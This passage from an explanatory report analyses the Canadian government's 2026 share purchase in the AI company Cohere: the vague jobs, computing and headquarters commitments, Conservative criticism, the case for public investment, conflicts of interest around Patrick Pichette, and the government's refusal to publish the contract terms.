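The government did not say who would receive the "regular reporting", how often, or what it would cover beyond jobs and investment, and it did not say that any of it would be public. The phrase could mean quarterly figures on a public website or a yearly letter from Cohere to CDEV.

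Who can check Cohere's progress depends on who receives the reports. If they go only to CDEV, its staff can judge whether Cohere is on schedule, but members of Parliament will have to ask for the results. If a minister tables them in Parliament, anyone can read them. A short public report could easily give the number of qualifying jobs in Canada, the amount committed to computing, and whether Ottawa has made the next payment, without revealing much about Cohere's business.

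The private reporting is one of the weaker parts of the announcement, because the government relied on it to reassure people that Cohere would deliver. Private reports can help the government enforce a contract, but they do little to show taxpayers that it is doing so.

The Conservatives asked for most of these missing terms within days. Venture investors read such contracts for a living, but those who spoke to Scott still had many questions after the announcement about the milestones Cohere must meet and the control Ottawa would get.

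### Checking the jobs promise

Nobody can check the promise of at least 1,000 new jobs without knowing the number of jobs from which the count begins. Cohere and Aleph Alpha together have more than 1,000 employees across several countries. The government did not say how many of them hold technical jobs in Canada, or on what date it will start counting. Cohere is growing quickly, so moving the starting date by six months could change the result noticeably.

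"Create" is also ambiguous. If Cohere hires 1,000 engineers in Toronto and lets 600 others go, it has created 1,000 jobs by one count and 400 by another. A job that lasts a few months in 2028 and disappears before the deadline might or might not count. "By 2030" could mean by the start of that year or by the end. A useful target would be a net increase in full-time staff from a published starting number, maintained for a stated period.

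Acquisitions could also inflate the job count. Besides merging with Aleph Alpha, Cohere has bought Aisle, a Czech cybersecurity startup, according to McLauchlan. The two companies' employees in Germany and the Czech Republic should not count unless they move to Canada. But if Cohere bought a Canadian company with 200 engineers, it could report 200 more technical jobs even though Canada had gained none. The published version of the promise does not exclude such jobs, though the contract may well do so, as such contracts often do.

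Ottawa is getting shares that it can later sell, so the $1.6 million invested per job isn't a fair measure of what each job costs taxpayers. If the shares hold their value, the jobs cost very little. The figure would make more sense as a cost per job if the shares became worthless.

### Checking the computing promise

The $1.7 billion for computing is easier to measure, but it is unclear whether Cohere must spend it by 2030. The government's release says that Cohere will *commit* the money by then, while BNN Bloomberg reported Carney as saying that the company would *invest* it. If a commitment is enough, Cohere could sign a ten-year rental agreement in December 2029 and have spent almost nothing by the deadline.

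The meaning of "additional" also depends on a baseline. Cohere was already part of the $725 million project in Cambridge, Ontario, that Ottawa supported with its earlier contribution. The new promise presumably comes on top of that, though the government did not name the existing projects that the promise excludes. The promised amount is only slightly larger than the government's maximum investment, so in principle Cohere could cover nearly all of it with federal money.

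The government also did not say who must supply the computing power. Cohere does not run its own data centres, so much of the $1.7 billion will probably go to a company that does. Ottawa's experience with CoreWeave made this an obvious point to settle, and in 2025 a senior official had expected later awards to favour Canadian suppliers. The published promise requires only that the infrastructure be in Canada, a condition an American operator could meet.

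The promises on research and safety are too vague to check. The government did not give a sum for the research partnerships or a number of students. Cohere was already working with the safety institute, so it can "keep working" with it without changing anything.

### What would count as leaving Canada

Carney said that Cohere would stay Canadian, but the published commitment covers only the company's incorporation and headquarters. A company's place of incorporation is a matter of public record, though nearly all its employees can work in another country.

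The meaning of "headquarters" is less clear. Cohere promised to maintain its Canadian headquarters, but it could keep that promise while having its second headquarters in Berlin and moving most of its senior managers there. The government has not published a definition that would rule this out.

A change of ownership might not break the commitment either, because a foreign company could buy every share of Cohere and leave its incorporation and Toronto office unchanged. The patents, software and models could also move to a subsidiary elsewhere. Lewis asked about guarantees that Cohere would keep its technology and operations in Canada, but the public list contains no such guarantee for its existing technology.

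Cohere released its Command A+ model openly in May 2026, so a ministry with a copy could keep using it even if the company moved abroad. 智东西 reported that a compressed version runs on just two Nvidia H100 chips. But models become outdated quickly, and Ottawa is paying mainly for the people who will build the next ones.

A stronger commitment would specify where the chief executive and most of the senior team must work, how much of the research must happen in Canada, which company must own the intellectual property, and how long these obligations last. The jobs and computing promises run to 2030, but the government gave no end date for the headquarters promise. It may be permanent, or it may lapse when Ottawa sells its shares.

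## The Conservative challenge and the government's case for investing, November 2026

By 2 November 2026, four days after the announcement, two Conservative MPs had publicly questioned the deal. Adam Chambers mainly asked why Ottawa had invested at all, and Leslyn Lewis asked what it had received for the money.

### What the two MPs asked

Chambers called the investment good news for Cohere and welcomed the company's growth. But he told McIntyre, "I don't know why the government has to be on the cap table" for Cohere to succeed. (A cap table lists a company's owners and their stakes.) He said Canada has very large pension plans and plenty of investors interested in technology. "So what's the gap the government was trying to fill in this case?" he asked. He would not say whether the deal was good or bad for taxpayers until Ottawa explained what the money had secured.

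In a statement on X, Lewis asked how much of Cohere Canadians would own and what say they would have in its direction. She also asked what guaranteed that the company would keep its technology and operations in Canada, and what would happen if someone bought it or if it failed to meet its commitments. Anyone with the contract could probably answer these questions quickly. She wrote that Conservatives would press for "clear terms, measurable benefits and accountability for every taxpayer dollar".

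CDEV declined to tell The Logic what the government had agreed to. The public still doesn't know whether the contract forbids CDEV from discussing the terms or CDEV chose not to.

Lewis had recent cases to draw on when she asked about broken promises. In December 2025 the Conservatives attacked federal support for the steelmaker Algoma and the carmaker Stellantis over job losses and unfulfilled job guarantees, according to a computer-generated summary in openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #66 of the 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2025). US tariffs had hurt both industries. The cases are a useful warning for Cohere because a company can sincerely promise jobs and then lose the business that was going to pay for them.

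The party had also asked about safeguards before Ottawa announced the investment. On 9 June 2026, five days after the AI strategy came out, Yonah Martin, the deputy leader of the opposition in the Senate, asked the government what would protect public money meant for "Canadian AI champions". She complained that earlier Liberal projects had benefited "well-connected insiders with limited transparency and questionable results" (Senate of Canada, *Question Period*, 2026). Her examples included the engineering company SNC-Lavalin and GC Strategies, a government IT contractor. In November, MPs questioned Patrick Pichette, the government's digital transformation chief, about his ties to Cohere (McIntyre, *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere*, 2026).

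The Conservatives have led the public challenge. The Bloc Québécois and the New Democrats have been much less visible, although the Conservatives may need their votes to obtain the contract.

### Whether to invest and whether to publish

Critics of the deal say that the government should not have invested and that it should publish the terms, though a person can hold either view without the other.

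Early reactions from outside Parliament divided roughly along these lines. According to *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve*, policy specialists doubted that government should be picking winners or betting so much on one company, while venture investors had questions about the terms. Those investors may well approve of the purchase. Technology leaders and nationalists publicly celebrated it, but they could also want to see the terms.

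The reverse position is less common but also makes sense. Someone who thinks Ottawa should never have bought the shares might still want the contract kept private, because publishing it could weaken Cohere in a later negotiation and reduce the value of taxpayers' stake.

Jim Balsillie, the former co-chief executive of BlackBerry maker Research in Motion, argued that the deal undermines the case for strategic government investments. This suggests that he supports such investments in principle but worries that Ottawa has set a bad example with this one.

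The two complaints also call for different evidence. Publishing the contract would answer nearly all of Lewis's questions but only partly address Chambers's complaint, which also depends on what private investors would have done if Ottawa had not invested. Whether the government should disclose more is a separate question from whether it was right to invest.

### Whether private investors would have paid

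Economists call the issue that Chambers raised *additionality*: whether public money achieves something that private money would not have achieved anyway. He stated only part of the argument to McIntyre. Filled in, it goes roughly like this:

1. Private investors buy shares when they expect the return to justify the price and the risk.
2. If Ottawa obtained strong terms, private investors would have wanted the same terms, and they have enough money to have supplied the $1.6 billion. In that case public money achieved nothing extra.
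3. If private investors would have refused the terms, the shares were worth less than Ottawa paid, and taxpayers covered the difference.
4. The investment was therefore either unnecessary or a bad deal for taxpayers.

There is some evidence for the second step. Cohere described its US$500 million round in August 2025 as oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more than the company planned to take. The federal pension manager PSP Investments took part, and the Healthcare of Ontario Pension Plan joined as a new investor. When the company extended the round a month later, Hemmadi (2025) listed both among its major Canadian backers in *Cohere raises another US$100M as BDC joins backers*. So at least two of the large pension plans Chambers had in mind were already willing to own part of Cohere.

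But the 2026 round is about eight times as large as the 2025 round and its extension combined. A pension fund that bought shares at a valuation of US$6.8 billion may not want many more at US$20.5 billion. It would help to know whether CDEV or Cohere offered the Canadian funds a place in the new round, and how the funds responded.

Nobody outside the negotiations knows what Cohere would have done without Ottawa's money. It might have raised the $1.6 billion elsewhere at the same price, in which case Chambers is right, or settled for $5.4 billion and grown more slowly, in which case public money paid for faster growth.

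Or Cohere might have lowered its share price until private investors provided the whole $7 billion. If that had required cutting the pre-money valuation by 10%, the new investors would have received about 21.3% of the company instead of 19.6%, with the difference coming from the existing owners. In that case, the federal investment mostly spared Cohere's founders, employees and earlier backers from giving up slightly more of the company, which is hard to justify as a use of public money.

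The second step also treats all private money as equivalent. A foreign investor could have supplied the $1.6 billion and then pushed Cohere to move its research abroad. Ottawa's money would have made a difference in that case, even though Cohere could have raised the same sum without it. I think this is the best reply to Chambers, though it depends on Ottawa having a way to keep the research in Canada.

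Supporters of state investment also argue that public money can attract private money. In June, Benjamin Bergen, head of the Canadian Venture Capital and Private Equity Association, told The Logic that the AI strategy's measures could "crowd in domestic private investment" if "done right". Solomon used the same phrase on the day of the Cohere announcement, but he was talking about the planned Tech Growth Fund for small and medium-sized companies (McLauchlan, 2026, *Cohere deal won't be last time feds take stake in Canadian tech*).

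A government commitment can reassure investors about a little-known startup, but Cohere had less need of that reassurance. Nvidia already owned shares in the company, and Schwarz had committed US$600 million months earlier. The government's case would be stronger if some investors had made their money conditional on Ottawa's. The government could disclose any such condition without revealing the price.

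Even if private investors would have paid, the investment could still make money for taxpayers. But the federal government borrows, and the Conservatives have condemned its $1-trillion debt and mounting interest costs, according to the summary in openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #118 of the 45th Parliament, 1st session*. At an assumed interest rate of 3.5%, a debt of $1.6 billion grows to about $2.04 billion in seven years, so the shares would have to gain about 27% to cover the interest. Cohere could easily manage that if it keeps growing, but taxpayers would bear the risk that it doesn't.

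### The government's reasons

Ministers have given several reasons for the investment, and some of them answer Chambers better than others.

Carney emphasised control over sensitive data, arguing in the Prime Minister's release that the faster Cohere grows, the more control businesses and governments will have over where their data is stored and who can see it. However, a bank that installs Cohere's software on its own servers gets this control whether or not Ottawa owns shares, and a government that only wanted to protect its files could also buy the software.

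Owning shares makes more sense as protection against losing the company that would build the next models. Solomon made roughly this argument in late November, when he said, "Canada is not gonna wait for others to build the AI," and added that those others might be people Canadians don't know or trust (Soltys, 2026, *Why Canada invested in Cohere*).

Solomon also presented the stake as a way to keep companies in Canada. On the day of the announcement, he said founders "should not have to leave Canada" to succeed globally. Soltys cited two AI chip companies, Taalas and Tenstorrent, as examples of the losses the government wants to prevent, whether through a foreign takeover or a move to the United States. Solomon described his job to Soltys as giving such companies reasons not to leave.

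A large domestic investor is a plausible reason for Cohere to stay in Canada. But the government did not say in its release that Cohere had considered leaving, and a promise to stay achieves little if the company would have stayed anyway. The promise would matter most if Cohere later received a tempting foreign offer, and its value would then depend on what Ottawa could do to stop the sale.

Solomon told McLauchlan that the investment "gives us a seat at the table to control and build this technology", though "control" is a strong word for a stake of about 4.5%. His remark partly answers Lewis's question about influence if he meant a seat on Cohere's board, but it gives Canadians very little information if he was speaking figuratively.

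The remaining reason is that Canadians will share in Cohere's success. The full $1.6 billion is about $39 for each of Canada's roughly 41 million people, and if Cohere's value doubled without any dilution, each person's share would gain $39. This is an advantage over a grant, but it doesn't explain why the government had to be the investor. Private investors want those gains just as much, so this reason alone doesn't answer Chambers's question.

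### Champagne's "poster child"

François-Philippe Champagne, the finance minister, made the government's most ambitious case for investing on 2 November, in an on-stage interview at the Canadian Club of Ottawa. When Brian Platt of Bloomberg asked whether the government wanted to buy stakes in more companies, Champagne called Cohere "a poster child of what you want to do", as *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment* (2026) reported the next day.

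He argued that "scale matters" in strategic industries, that other countries had supported their own AI champions, and that the state should be more involved in building Canadian ones. He also said that Canadians should be proud of the Canada Strong Fund's investments, just as they should be proud of the one in Cohere.

The argument from scale is reasonable, since training advanced models is expensive and a small investment might achieve nothing. Gomez, quoted by Trinh, said Canada now had "the largest AI company outside the United States and China", but OpenAI and Anthropic are still far larger than Cohere. If survival depends on scale, $1.6 billion may be too little, and Ottawa could face requests for more.

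Champagne is right that other governments are buying shares. McLauchlan cites the American government's 10% stake in the chip maker Intel, and notes that Ottawa announced plans in the summer for a $400 million stake in Teck Resources, a mining company. Intel, which is publicly traded, announced the price per share and said that the American government would have no board seat. Cohere is private and does not have the same duties to disclose, but the Intel purchase shows that a government can invest in a strategic technology company without hiding the basic terms.

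Champagne's remarks also made the disclosure dispute more important. McLauchlan describes the Cohere commitment as probably the largest Ottawa has ever made for shares in a technology company. If it is the model for later deals, the $25 billion Canada Strong Fund could make about fifteen more of that size. Parliament could decide what the public should know about those deals much more easily before Ottawa signs them than afterward.

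### What the jobs and the headquarters might cost

Chambers's argument is weakest in its third step, where a deal that private investors would refuse counts as a bad deal for taxpayers. A private investor gains nothing from an engineer's job being in Toronto rather than Berlin, but the Canadian government does. It collects taxes on the salary, and the engineer may later start another company nearby. The two kinds of investor should therefore apply different tests:

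a private investor should buy if: value of the shares ≥ price

a government should buy if: value of the shares + public benefits ≥ price

The public benefits include only those that the investment causes. Jobs that Cohere would have created anyway don't count.

Suppose the government pays the full $1.6 billion for shares worth $1.3 billion. A private investor should refuse, but the government might sensibly accept if it thinks the jobs, the headquarters and a secure supply of Canadian AI are together worth at least $300 million. The extra $300 million would in effect be a subsidy. If the only benefit were the 1,000 promised jobs, the subsidy would be $300,000 per job, or $600,000 for each additional job if Cohere would have created half of them without the deal.

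People can reasonably disagree about whether such a price is worth paying, but they can't yet find out what it is, because the value of the shares and the strength of Cohere's promises both depend on the unpublished terms.

The government's best defence of the investment therefore relies on facts it has not published. It may be right that the public benefits justify the price, but outsiders cannot verify this. Publishing the terms would show how large the benefits need to be, although economists would still disagree about the value of a Canadian AI company.

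### How "commercial" the investment is

The government also describes the purchase as a "commercial investment" made alongside private investors, which offers some reassurance about the price. Schwarz and Nvidia are investing their own money and presumably examined the company carefully. If Ottawa paid the same price and received the same rights, it is unlikely to have overpaid by much, unless they did too. But both companies may have had reasons to invest beyond the return on the shares, since Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use and Schwarz was already heavily invested in Aleph Alpha.

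The description "commercial" is harder to reconcile with the argument about jobs and the headquarters. If Ottawa paid the same price as everyone else for the same shares, it got Cohere's promises for free. A company is most likely to give away promises that cost it little, such as hiring people it already planned to hire. If the promises do cost Cohere money, all its shareholders bear the cost, and the private ones would normally want something in return. Ottawa may have paid a higher price or accepted weaker rights, in which case it bought public benefits as well as shares, and "commercial" is an incomplete description.

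The two can be reconciled if Cohere already intends to hire 1,000 people in Canada, because promising to do so then commits it to little extra today. The promise would become valuable if the company changed its mind in 2028. Ottawa would have obtained a kind of insurance while giving up little in return and still investing on commercial terms. But this works only if the promise is binding and the penalty for breaking it is large enough to matter, which is what Lewis asked about.

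The government may also have a legal reason to use the word "commercial". Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on subsidies, a government's purchase of shares generally confers a benefit only if it is inconsistent with the usual practice of private investors. Ottawa therefore has a reason to present the purchase as ordinary, even while ministers tell Canadians that it serves a national purpose.

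The government could resolve part of the dispute by confirming that it paid the same price as Schwarz for the same class of share. This would reveal very little to Cohere's competitors. Taxpayers would have a much better idea of whether they were paying a premium for Cohere's promises, though they would still need to know what happens if Cohere breaks them.

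## Questions about conflicts of interest, November 2026

In November the dispute widened from what Ottawa had bought to whether it could still make fair decisions about a company it partly owned. Soltys quoted Lucy Hargreaves, the chief executive of Build Canada, as saying the government was becoming "the owner, the funder, the customer and the regulator" of the same companies. Conservative MPs focused on Patrick Pichette, who sat on Cohere's board until September and now runs the agency that buys much of the government's technology.

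Ministers can't easily dismiss Hargreaves as hostile to the industry. Build Canada campaigns for faster economic growth. In *Carney is Selling Off Canada’s Publicly Owned Tech Gem. Why?*, Holcroft (2026) criticised the group for leading a push to privatise a state-owned technology centre.

### Where the four roles conflict

The most obvious conflict is between owning Cohere and buying from it. The Deep Dive's *Canada To Fund AI Firms And Take Equity Stakes* suggested that this combination might prove more sensitive than the shares themselves. Suppose the government holds a tender for an AI assistant and a rival offers a better product than Cohere at the same price. As a customer, Ottawa should choose the rival. As an owner, it gains if Cohere wins, and on paper the gain could be surprisingly large. Investors value Cohere at roughly 50 times its recurring revenue. If they applied that multiple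 to a new contract worth $10 million a year, a 4.5% stake would rise in value by more than twice the contract's annual price:

$10 million × 50 × 4.5% = $22.5 million

Investors would probably discount revenue from a shareholder, so the real effect would be smaller. The civil servants running the tender would not receive any of it. But a minister who has to defend the value of the stake would be glad to announce the contract.

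ISED's roles as customer and funder could conflict when its twelve-month licence for North comes up for renewal. If few employees use the software, the department should let the licence lapse. But ISED also manages the $240 million contribution to Cohere, so dropping the company's product would embarrass the department. Renewing a little-used licence would amount to a small subsidy without the usual conditions.

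Cohere must repay part of that contribution under conditions Ottawa has not published, and this could bring Ottawa's interests as funder and as owner into conflict. If $100 million fell due and Cohere asked for more time, Ottawa should normally collect as funder, but as owner it might prefer to leave the cash in the company. The conflict is financially weak while Cohere is healthy, because Ottawa would receive the full $100 million and lose only about $4.5 million through its shares. It would be much stronger if Cohere were close to failing and a demand for repayment put the whole $1.6 billion at risk.

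A new privacy law could set the government's interests as a Cohere shareholder against its duties as a regulator. Requiring AI developers to get consent before they train models on personal information might protect Canadians, but it would also raise Cohere's costs and lower the value of the government's shares. Cohere already has access to the people who would decide on such a law and, unlike most companies that lobby the government, has it as a shareholder. The IJF, a Canadian investigative news outlet, reported that Cohere had registered to lobby nine government bodies, including the Prime Minister's Office, about the G7 summit and Canada's leadership in AI.

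Government departments that use Cohere's products have their own interest in the rules for using them. The Logic reported that the Privy Council Office, Global Affairs Canada and the federal employment department were testing ISED's Cohere-based summarising tool. If the government had to decide whether civil servants may enter citizens' records into such tools, departments that relied on them would have a reason to favour a loose rule. The Walrus' *Cohere Is Canada’s Biggest AI Hope. Why Is It So American?* (2025) warned of a similar problem a year before the share purchase and suggested that Ottawa borrow privacy and copyright protections from the European Union's AI Act.

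The last pair of roles is funder and regulator. The Canadian AI Safety Institute is probably the nearest thing Canada has to a safety inspector for advanced AI, though it is not strictly a regulator because it can't ban a model. The government set it up inside ISED, the department that finances Cohere. If the institute found that Cohere's next model was easy to misuse, publishing the result would serve the public but embarrass the department.

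Governments have conflicts of interest like these fairly often. Ottawa regulated airlines while it owned part of Air Canada, and it regulates pipelines while it owns Trans Mountain. Hargreaves has identified a real problem, which is a reason to keep the decisions separate and visible, but it doesn't by itself show that the government should not own shares.

### The Pichette hearing

Pichette appeared on 19 November before the House of Commons government operations and estimates committee, which examines government spending and services. Carney had chosen him in September to lead Digital Transformation Canada, a new agency that will absorb Shared Services Canada, the federal IT department, according to Hemmadi (2026). Part of the agency's job is to use federal purchasing to support Canadian technology companies, so it has to buy carefully while also promoting the industry.

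Pichette was once Google's chief financial officer. He then spent more than eight years as a partner at Inovia Capital, a Montréal venture capital firm, where he led its investment in Cohere. Inovia co-led Cohere's 2025 financing round and is also taking part in the Series E.

He told MPs that he had left Cohere's board when he took the government job and had not been in contact with the company since. He would leave decisions about Cohere to his agency's new chief operating officer. He acknowledged knowing over the summer, before his appointment, that Cohere and the government were discussing an investment, but said he had no part in Inovia's latest purchase, McIntyre reported.

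Dan Mazier, a Conservative MP, asked about advice that Pichette gave to the government's AI strategy task force in November 2025, when he urged Ottawa to declare Cohere a national champion. Pichette was then a partner at a firm that owned part of Cohere, so he stood to gain if the government agreed. Investors commonly promote their own companies, which is not improper if they disclose their interest. Joly had already announced the policy about two months before Pichette recommended it.

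The timing of his appointment is more awkward, because Pichette was a director of a company seeking federal money for at least part of the summer and was working for the government by September. There is no public evidence that he influenced the investment, which CDEV negotiated. But the government could usefully say when it first approached him about the job and whether CDEV's negotiators knew.

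The Conservatives had objected to him from the start. In a September statement published by the party, Lewis called him a "well-connected Liberal executive" who had donated the maximum allowed to Carney's leadership campaign. The donation is weak evidence of a conflict, because the legal limit in 2025 was only $1,750.

### Whether he still has a financial interest

Pichette probably still has an indirect interest in Cohere. He told the committee that he was a "passive shareholder" through Inovia and was setting up a blind trust, according to The Canadian Press' *New federal 'digital transformation' chief says he took the job* (2026). He expected to put his Inovia investments in the trust "in the coming weeks". BetaKit's *Feds appoint Patrick Pichette CEO of new digital transformation agency* reported that Inovia had told BetaKit in September that any interest he kept in its funds would go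 into a blind trust. The arrangement was therefore still incomplete more than two months later.

He also told MPs that he had no idea whether Inovia still owned any of Cohere. Cohere has publicly named the firm as an investor in the current round. Inovia has several funds, and Pichette may not have money in the ones now buying. But he led the firm's earlier investment, so his funds quite likely hold Cohere shares. If federal contracts raise Cohere's value, they could also raise the value of his interest in those funds.

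His salary of $1 a year doesn't resolve this concern, because someone with a large investment can gain much more from a rise in its value than from a civil servant's pay.

It would also help to know whether he ever held Cohere shares or options in his own name, since startups often give options to their directors. His statement that he had "cut all ties" with Cohere suggests that he holds none now.

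### How recusals, screens and blind trusts work

Canada's Conflict of Interest Act applies to ministers, their staff and most cabinet appointees. Under the Act, they have a conflict when an official decision gives them a chance to benefit themselves, their relatives or their friends, or to improperly benefit somebody else. They must then recuse themselves, which means taking no part in the discussion or decision.

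A conflict-of-interest screen is meant to divert files before they reach an official. The official and the federal ethics commissioner agree on which companies or subjects it covers, and a colleague redirects files about them. Walsh (2026) reported in *PM Carney asks ethics watchdog to impose conflict-of-interest screen* that Carney asked the commissioner in mid-November to impose a screen between himself and the chief executive of Telesat, a close friend whose company does extensive federal work.

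The person who runs a conflict-of-interest screen often works for the official it covers. Carney's chief of staff and the Clerk of the Privy Council, the most senior civil servant, administer an earlier screen on his business interests, according to *The Prime Minister Still Holds $6.8 Million in Brookfield Stock Options* (2026), an article by the civic monitoring project Parliament Audit. At Digital Transformation Canada, the chief operating officer presumably reports to Pichette. A subordinate can keep the Cohere files from him but will still know that he once wanted Ottawa to champion the company.

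It's unclear whether Pichette has a formal conflict-of-interest screen, which would normally appear in the commissioner's public registry. Leaving Cohere decisions to a deputy has much the same effect, and he said he was working closely with the commissioner.

The registry gives the public only partial information. A senior official's formal recusal leads to a public notice, but there is usually no notice when a screen diverts a file, so outsiders can't count how often the screen has been needed. An MP pointed out in the House of Commons ethics committee that Canadians can see which companies an official held shares in before taking office, but not what the shares were worth. Konrad von Finckenstein, the commissioner, replied that those who wrote the Act had already decided what the public should know, and that officials sell most significant holdings or put them in a blind trust.

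In a blind trust, a trustee manages the assets without telling the owner what they are. This works fairly well for shares on a stock exchange, because the trustee can sell them and the owner soon loses track of what the trust holds. Stakes in venture capital funds are much harder to sell, and investors commonly hold them for about ten years. Pichette could reasonably assume that his trust still contained his Inovia investments, so in Cohere's case, his recusal matters more than the trust.

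The Act also does not treat an interest in a decision "of general application" as a private interest. Choosing Cohere for a contract would clearly create a conflict for someone with money in the company, but a plan to put AI assistants in every department might not, even though Cohere would be among the companies most likely to benefit. Pichette's promise to stay out of matters involving Cohere is therefore ambiguous, because he could avoid decisions specifically about the company and still shape the market in which it sells.

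### The government's replies

The Conservatives raised the supposed conflicts again in question period on 26 November. According to Smith (2026), in *QP*, Jill McKnight replied for the government that Cohere would create jobs, and Taleeb Noormohamed said that Canadians wanted to back Canadian champions. Both replies defended the investment without explaining how the government would handle conflicts. Smith, a parliamentary journalist, thought the Conservatives were turning to "perceived (or otherwise invented)" conflicts after failing on immigration. This is a fair warning about their motives, but Pichette has an indirect interest in Cohere whatever those motives are.

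Soltys put Hargreaves's point to Solomon on The BetaKit Podcast, but his article introducing the episode doesn't report the minister's answer. In the edited interview, Riehl's *Q&A* (2026), Solomon complained that Canada grows companies and then "someone else harvests it and we lose the IP". That is a reason for the government to become an owner, but it doesn't settle who should decide when the owner and the customer would benefit from different choices.

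The government's best reply is that different people perform the four roles. CDEV, not Pichette's agency or ISED, negotiated the investment. The Privacy Commissioner answers to Parliament and enforces privacy law independently of ministers. If cabinet formally directs a Crown corporation, the government must table the directive in Parliament, though an informal phone call leaves no such record.

This separation reduces the risk that someone will award Cohere a contract to raise its share price, but it is weaker among ministers. Carney announced the investment and leads the cabinet that decides on AI laws. Solomon promotes Cohere, signed the 2025 memorandum with it and is responsible for AI policy.

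Distance from ministers doesn't guarantee good conduct either. Sustainable Development Technology Canada, a federally funded foundation that gave money to clean technology companies, long relied on its board members to declare their own conflicts. Nathalie Sinclair-Desgagné, then a Bloc Québécois MP, told a committee that the foundation had no conflict register until 2022 and that the Auditor General had found 41 cases between 2017 and 2020, according to openparliament.ca. There is no sign of similar problems at CDEV, but the case is a good reason for it to keep a register from the start.

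Procurement rules address much of the conflict between the government's roles as Cohere's owner and customer. In an open tender, the government must publish its criteria, and losing bidders can challenge the result before a trade tribunal. Canadian subsidiaries of companies such as Microsoft and Amazon would get the same preference as Cohere under the federal "Buy Canadian" policy, according to Research Money's *The Short Report* (2025), so the policy favours Cohere less than its name suggests. But these protections apply only when there is a competition, and ISED bought North without one. Ottawa could close most of this gap by requiring an independent review whenever a department wants to buy from Cohere without a tender.

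Outsiders can check much of this without seeing the investment contract. The ethics registry should show what Pichette has agreed to, and the procurement site shows which contracts Cohere wins and whether anyone else could bid.

Other concerns depend on the unpublished terms. The contract might commit the government to buying Cohere's software, which would weaken any later tender, or let Cohere demand compensation if new regulations hurt its business. It might also give the government a seat on Cohere's board. Directors owe loyalty to the company, so an official in that seat would have to act in Cohere's interest while working for its customer and regulator. There is no evidence that the contract contains any of these provisions, and the government could rule them out in a few sentences without revealing the price it paid.

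## Solomon's explanation for keeping the terms private, late November 2026

On 23 November 2026, twenty-five days after the announcement, BetaKit released a podcast episode in which Evan Solomon took questions about the deal. The host, Douglas Soltys, asked him how much Canadians could expect to know about "their growing tech portfolio". Solomon's position on Cohere was that taxpayers should not expect to learn more than the government had already told them.

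### What Solomon said

Soltys described the episode as part of a "quarterly accountability check-in" with the minister. He asked why Ottawa had chosen this approach and noted that public investments in private companies are still fairly new in Canada.

That novelty probably explains some of the disagreement about disclosure. Ottawa has traditionally supported technology companies through federal programs and Crown corporations that operate at arm's length from ministers, according to McLauchlan's *Cohere deal won't be last time feds take stake* (2026). Ottawa seems to have followed those corporations' practices in a far larger deal that the prime minister announced himself.

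BetaKit published an edited version of the interview on 27 November, with a headline about "why Canadians won't know the terms". In his introduction, Riehl wrote that Solomon had explained why taxpayers "shouldn't expect to learn more details". This left much less room for publishing the terms later than CDEV had left at the start of the month, when it declined to tell McIntyre what the government had agreed to. Solomon's position may not be final, though, because CDEV answers to Parliament through the finance minister.

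His position is also hard to reconcile with his October remark about "a seat at the table". If influence over Cohere is a reason to support the investment, the public can reasonably ask how much influence Ottawa has.

The government has not withdrawn its promise of "regular reporting," so Canadians may learn how many people Cohere has hired but not what happens if it hires too few.

Solomon gives his explanation in the recorded episode. The reasons below are those that governments and companies generally give for keeping such contracts private, and are not attributed to him.

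### The usual reasons for confidentiality

The most familiar reason for keeping such terms private is competition. Investors often tie their money to a company's plans, so a financing contract can contain product schedules, revenue targets and spending limits. A rival that read these details could launch a similar product earlier, or offer discounts when Cohere most needed new customers.

Other investors also have some claim to privacy, because they bought shares in a private company without agreeing to public scrutiny. According to Trinh, they include pension funds. Ottawa's contract may describe these investors' rights as well as its own.

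Publication could also weaken the government's position in later negotiations. If Ottawa let Cohere off with a mild penalty for missing its hiring target, the next company's lawyers would start by asking for the same term.

Some companies might refuse money from a government that publishes its contracts. Those with plenty of other offers would be the first to refuse, leaving the government to invest in weaker companies. This is probably the most serious of the four concerns for a government that wants to keep its best technology companies at home.

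The Communications Security Establishment gave a different reason, national security, when it declined to describe its contract with Cohere, The Logic reported. An intelligence agency's choice of software might reveal something about its work, but it's hard to see how Ottawa's ownership percentage could, and the government has called the purchase commercial.

### How much harm each term could do

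These reasons are much stronger for some terms than for others.

Publishing the percentage would reveal almost nothing to a rival. Cohere announced its own target and valuation, which is common among private companies. The Toronto financial firm Wealthsimple published a post-money valuation of $13.8 billion in the same week, as Scott noted. With the maximum sum also public, the percentage would mostly allow people to check Ottawa's price:

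valuation implied by Ottawa's price = sum invested ÷ percentage received

If the government gets 4.5% for $1.6 billion, it is paying the announced price, and disclosing the percentage would be harmless. If it gets only 4%, the implied valuation is $40 billion, and it is paying about 12% more than Cohere's announcement suggests. That would be embarrassing, but it's also what taxpayers would most want to know. Later instalments may have different prices, but the government could deal with this by publishing the percentage it has bought so far.

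Disclosing the class of share raises a real privacy issue, because other Series E investors may hold the same shares. But the rights attached to each class may already be public. Canadian corporate law generally requires a company with more than one class of share to set out each class's rights in its articles, a founding document that anyone can order from a government registry. Companies normally put liquidation preferences there. Cohere's articles could therefore show what protection each class carries, though they would not show which class Ottawa bought or the terms of any side agreement.

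The finance professors Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev used the American equivalents of these documents to study 135 private companies with reported valuations above US$1 billion. In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020), they found that those valuations averaged 48% above the companies' fair value, because the usual method values every share the same as the newest, best protected ones. Cohere's $35.7 billion valuation may be inflated in the same way, so the share class matters for judging the price as well as the risk.

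A board seat would be hard to hide for long because corporate registries list directors by name. A board observer would not appear in those registries, but naming one would not obviously harm Cohere.

The case for publishing vetoes is even stronger, because secrecy can make them less useful. A foreign company might spend months preparing an offer for Cohere before finding out that Ottawa can block it. If the veto were public, some companies would never start preparing an offer. The same is true of penalties for moving the headquarters.

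Some of Cohere's customers, which according to Trinh include the German submarine maker TKMS, would probably want to know about these rights too. A foreign defence company that buys "sovereign" AI has good reason to ask how much say the Canadian government has over its supplier. If Ottawa has very little, disclosing that could help Cohere's sales.

The strongest case for secrecy is for product milestones. If, for example, Cohere had to release a new model by March 2028 to receive its next instalment, publishing that date would let rivals plan around it and would alert customers to any delay, even one of a few weeks. Milestones for jobs and computing are less sensitive because the government has published the 2030 targets, though yearly targets might reveal how quickly Cohere plans to expand.

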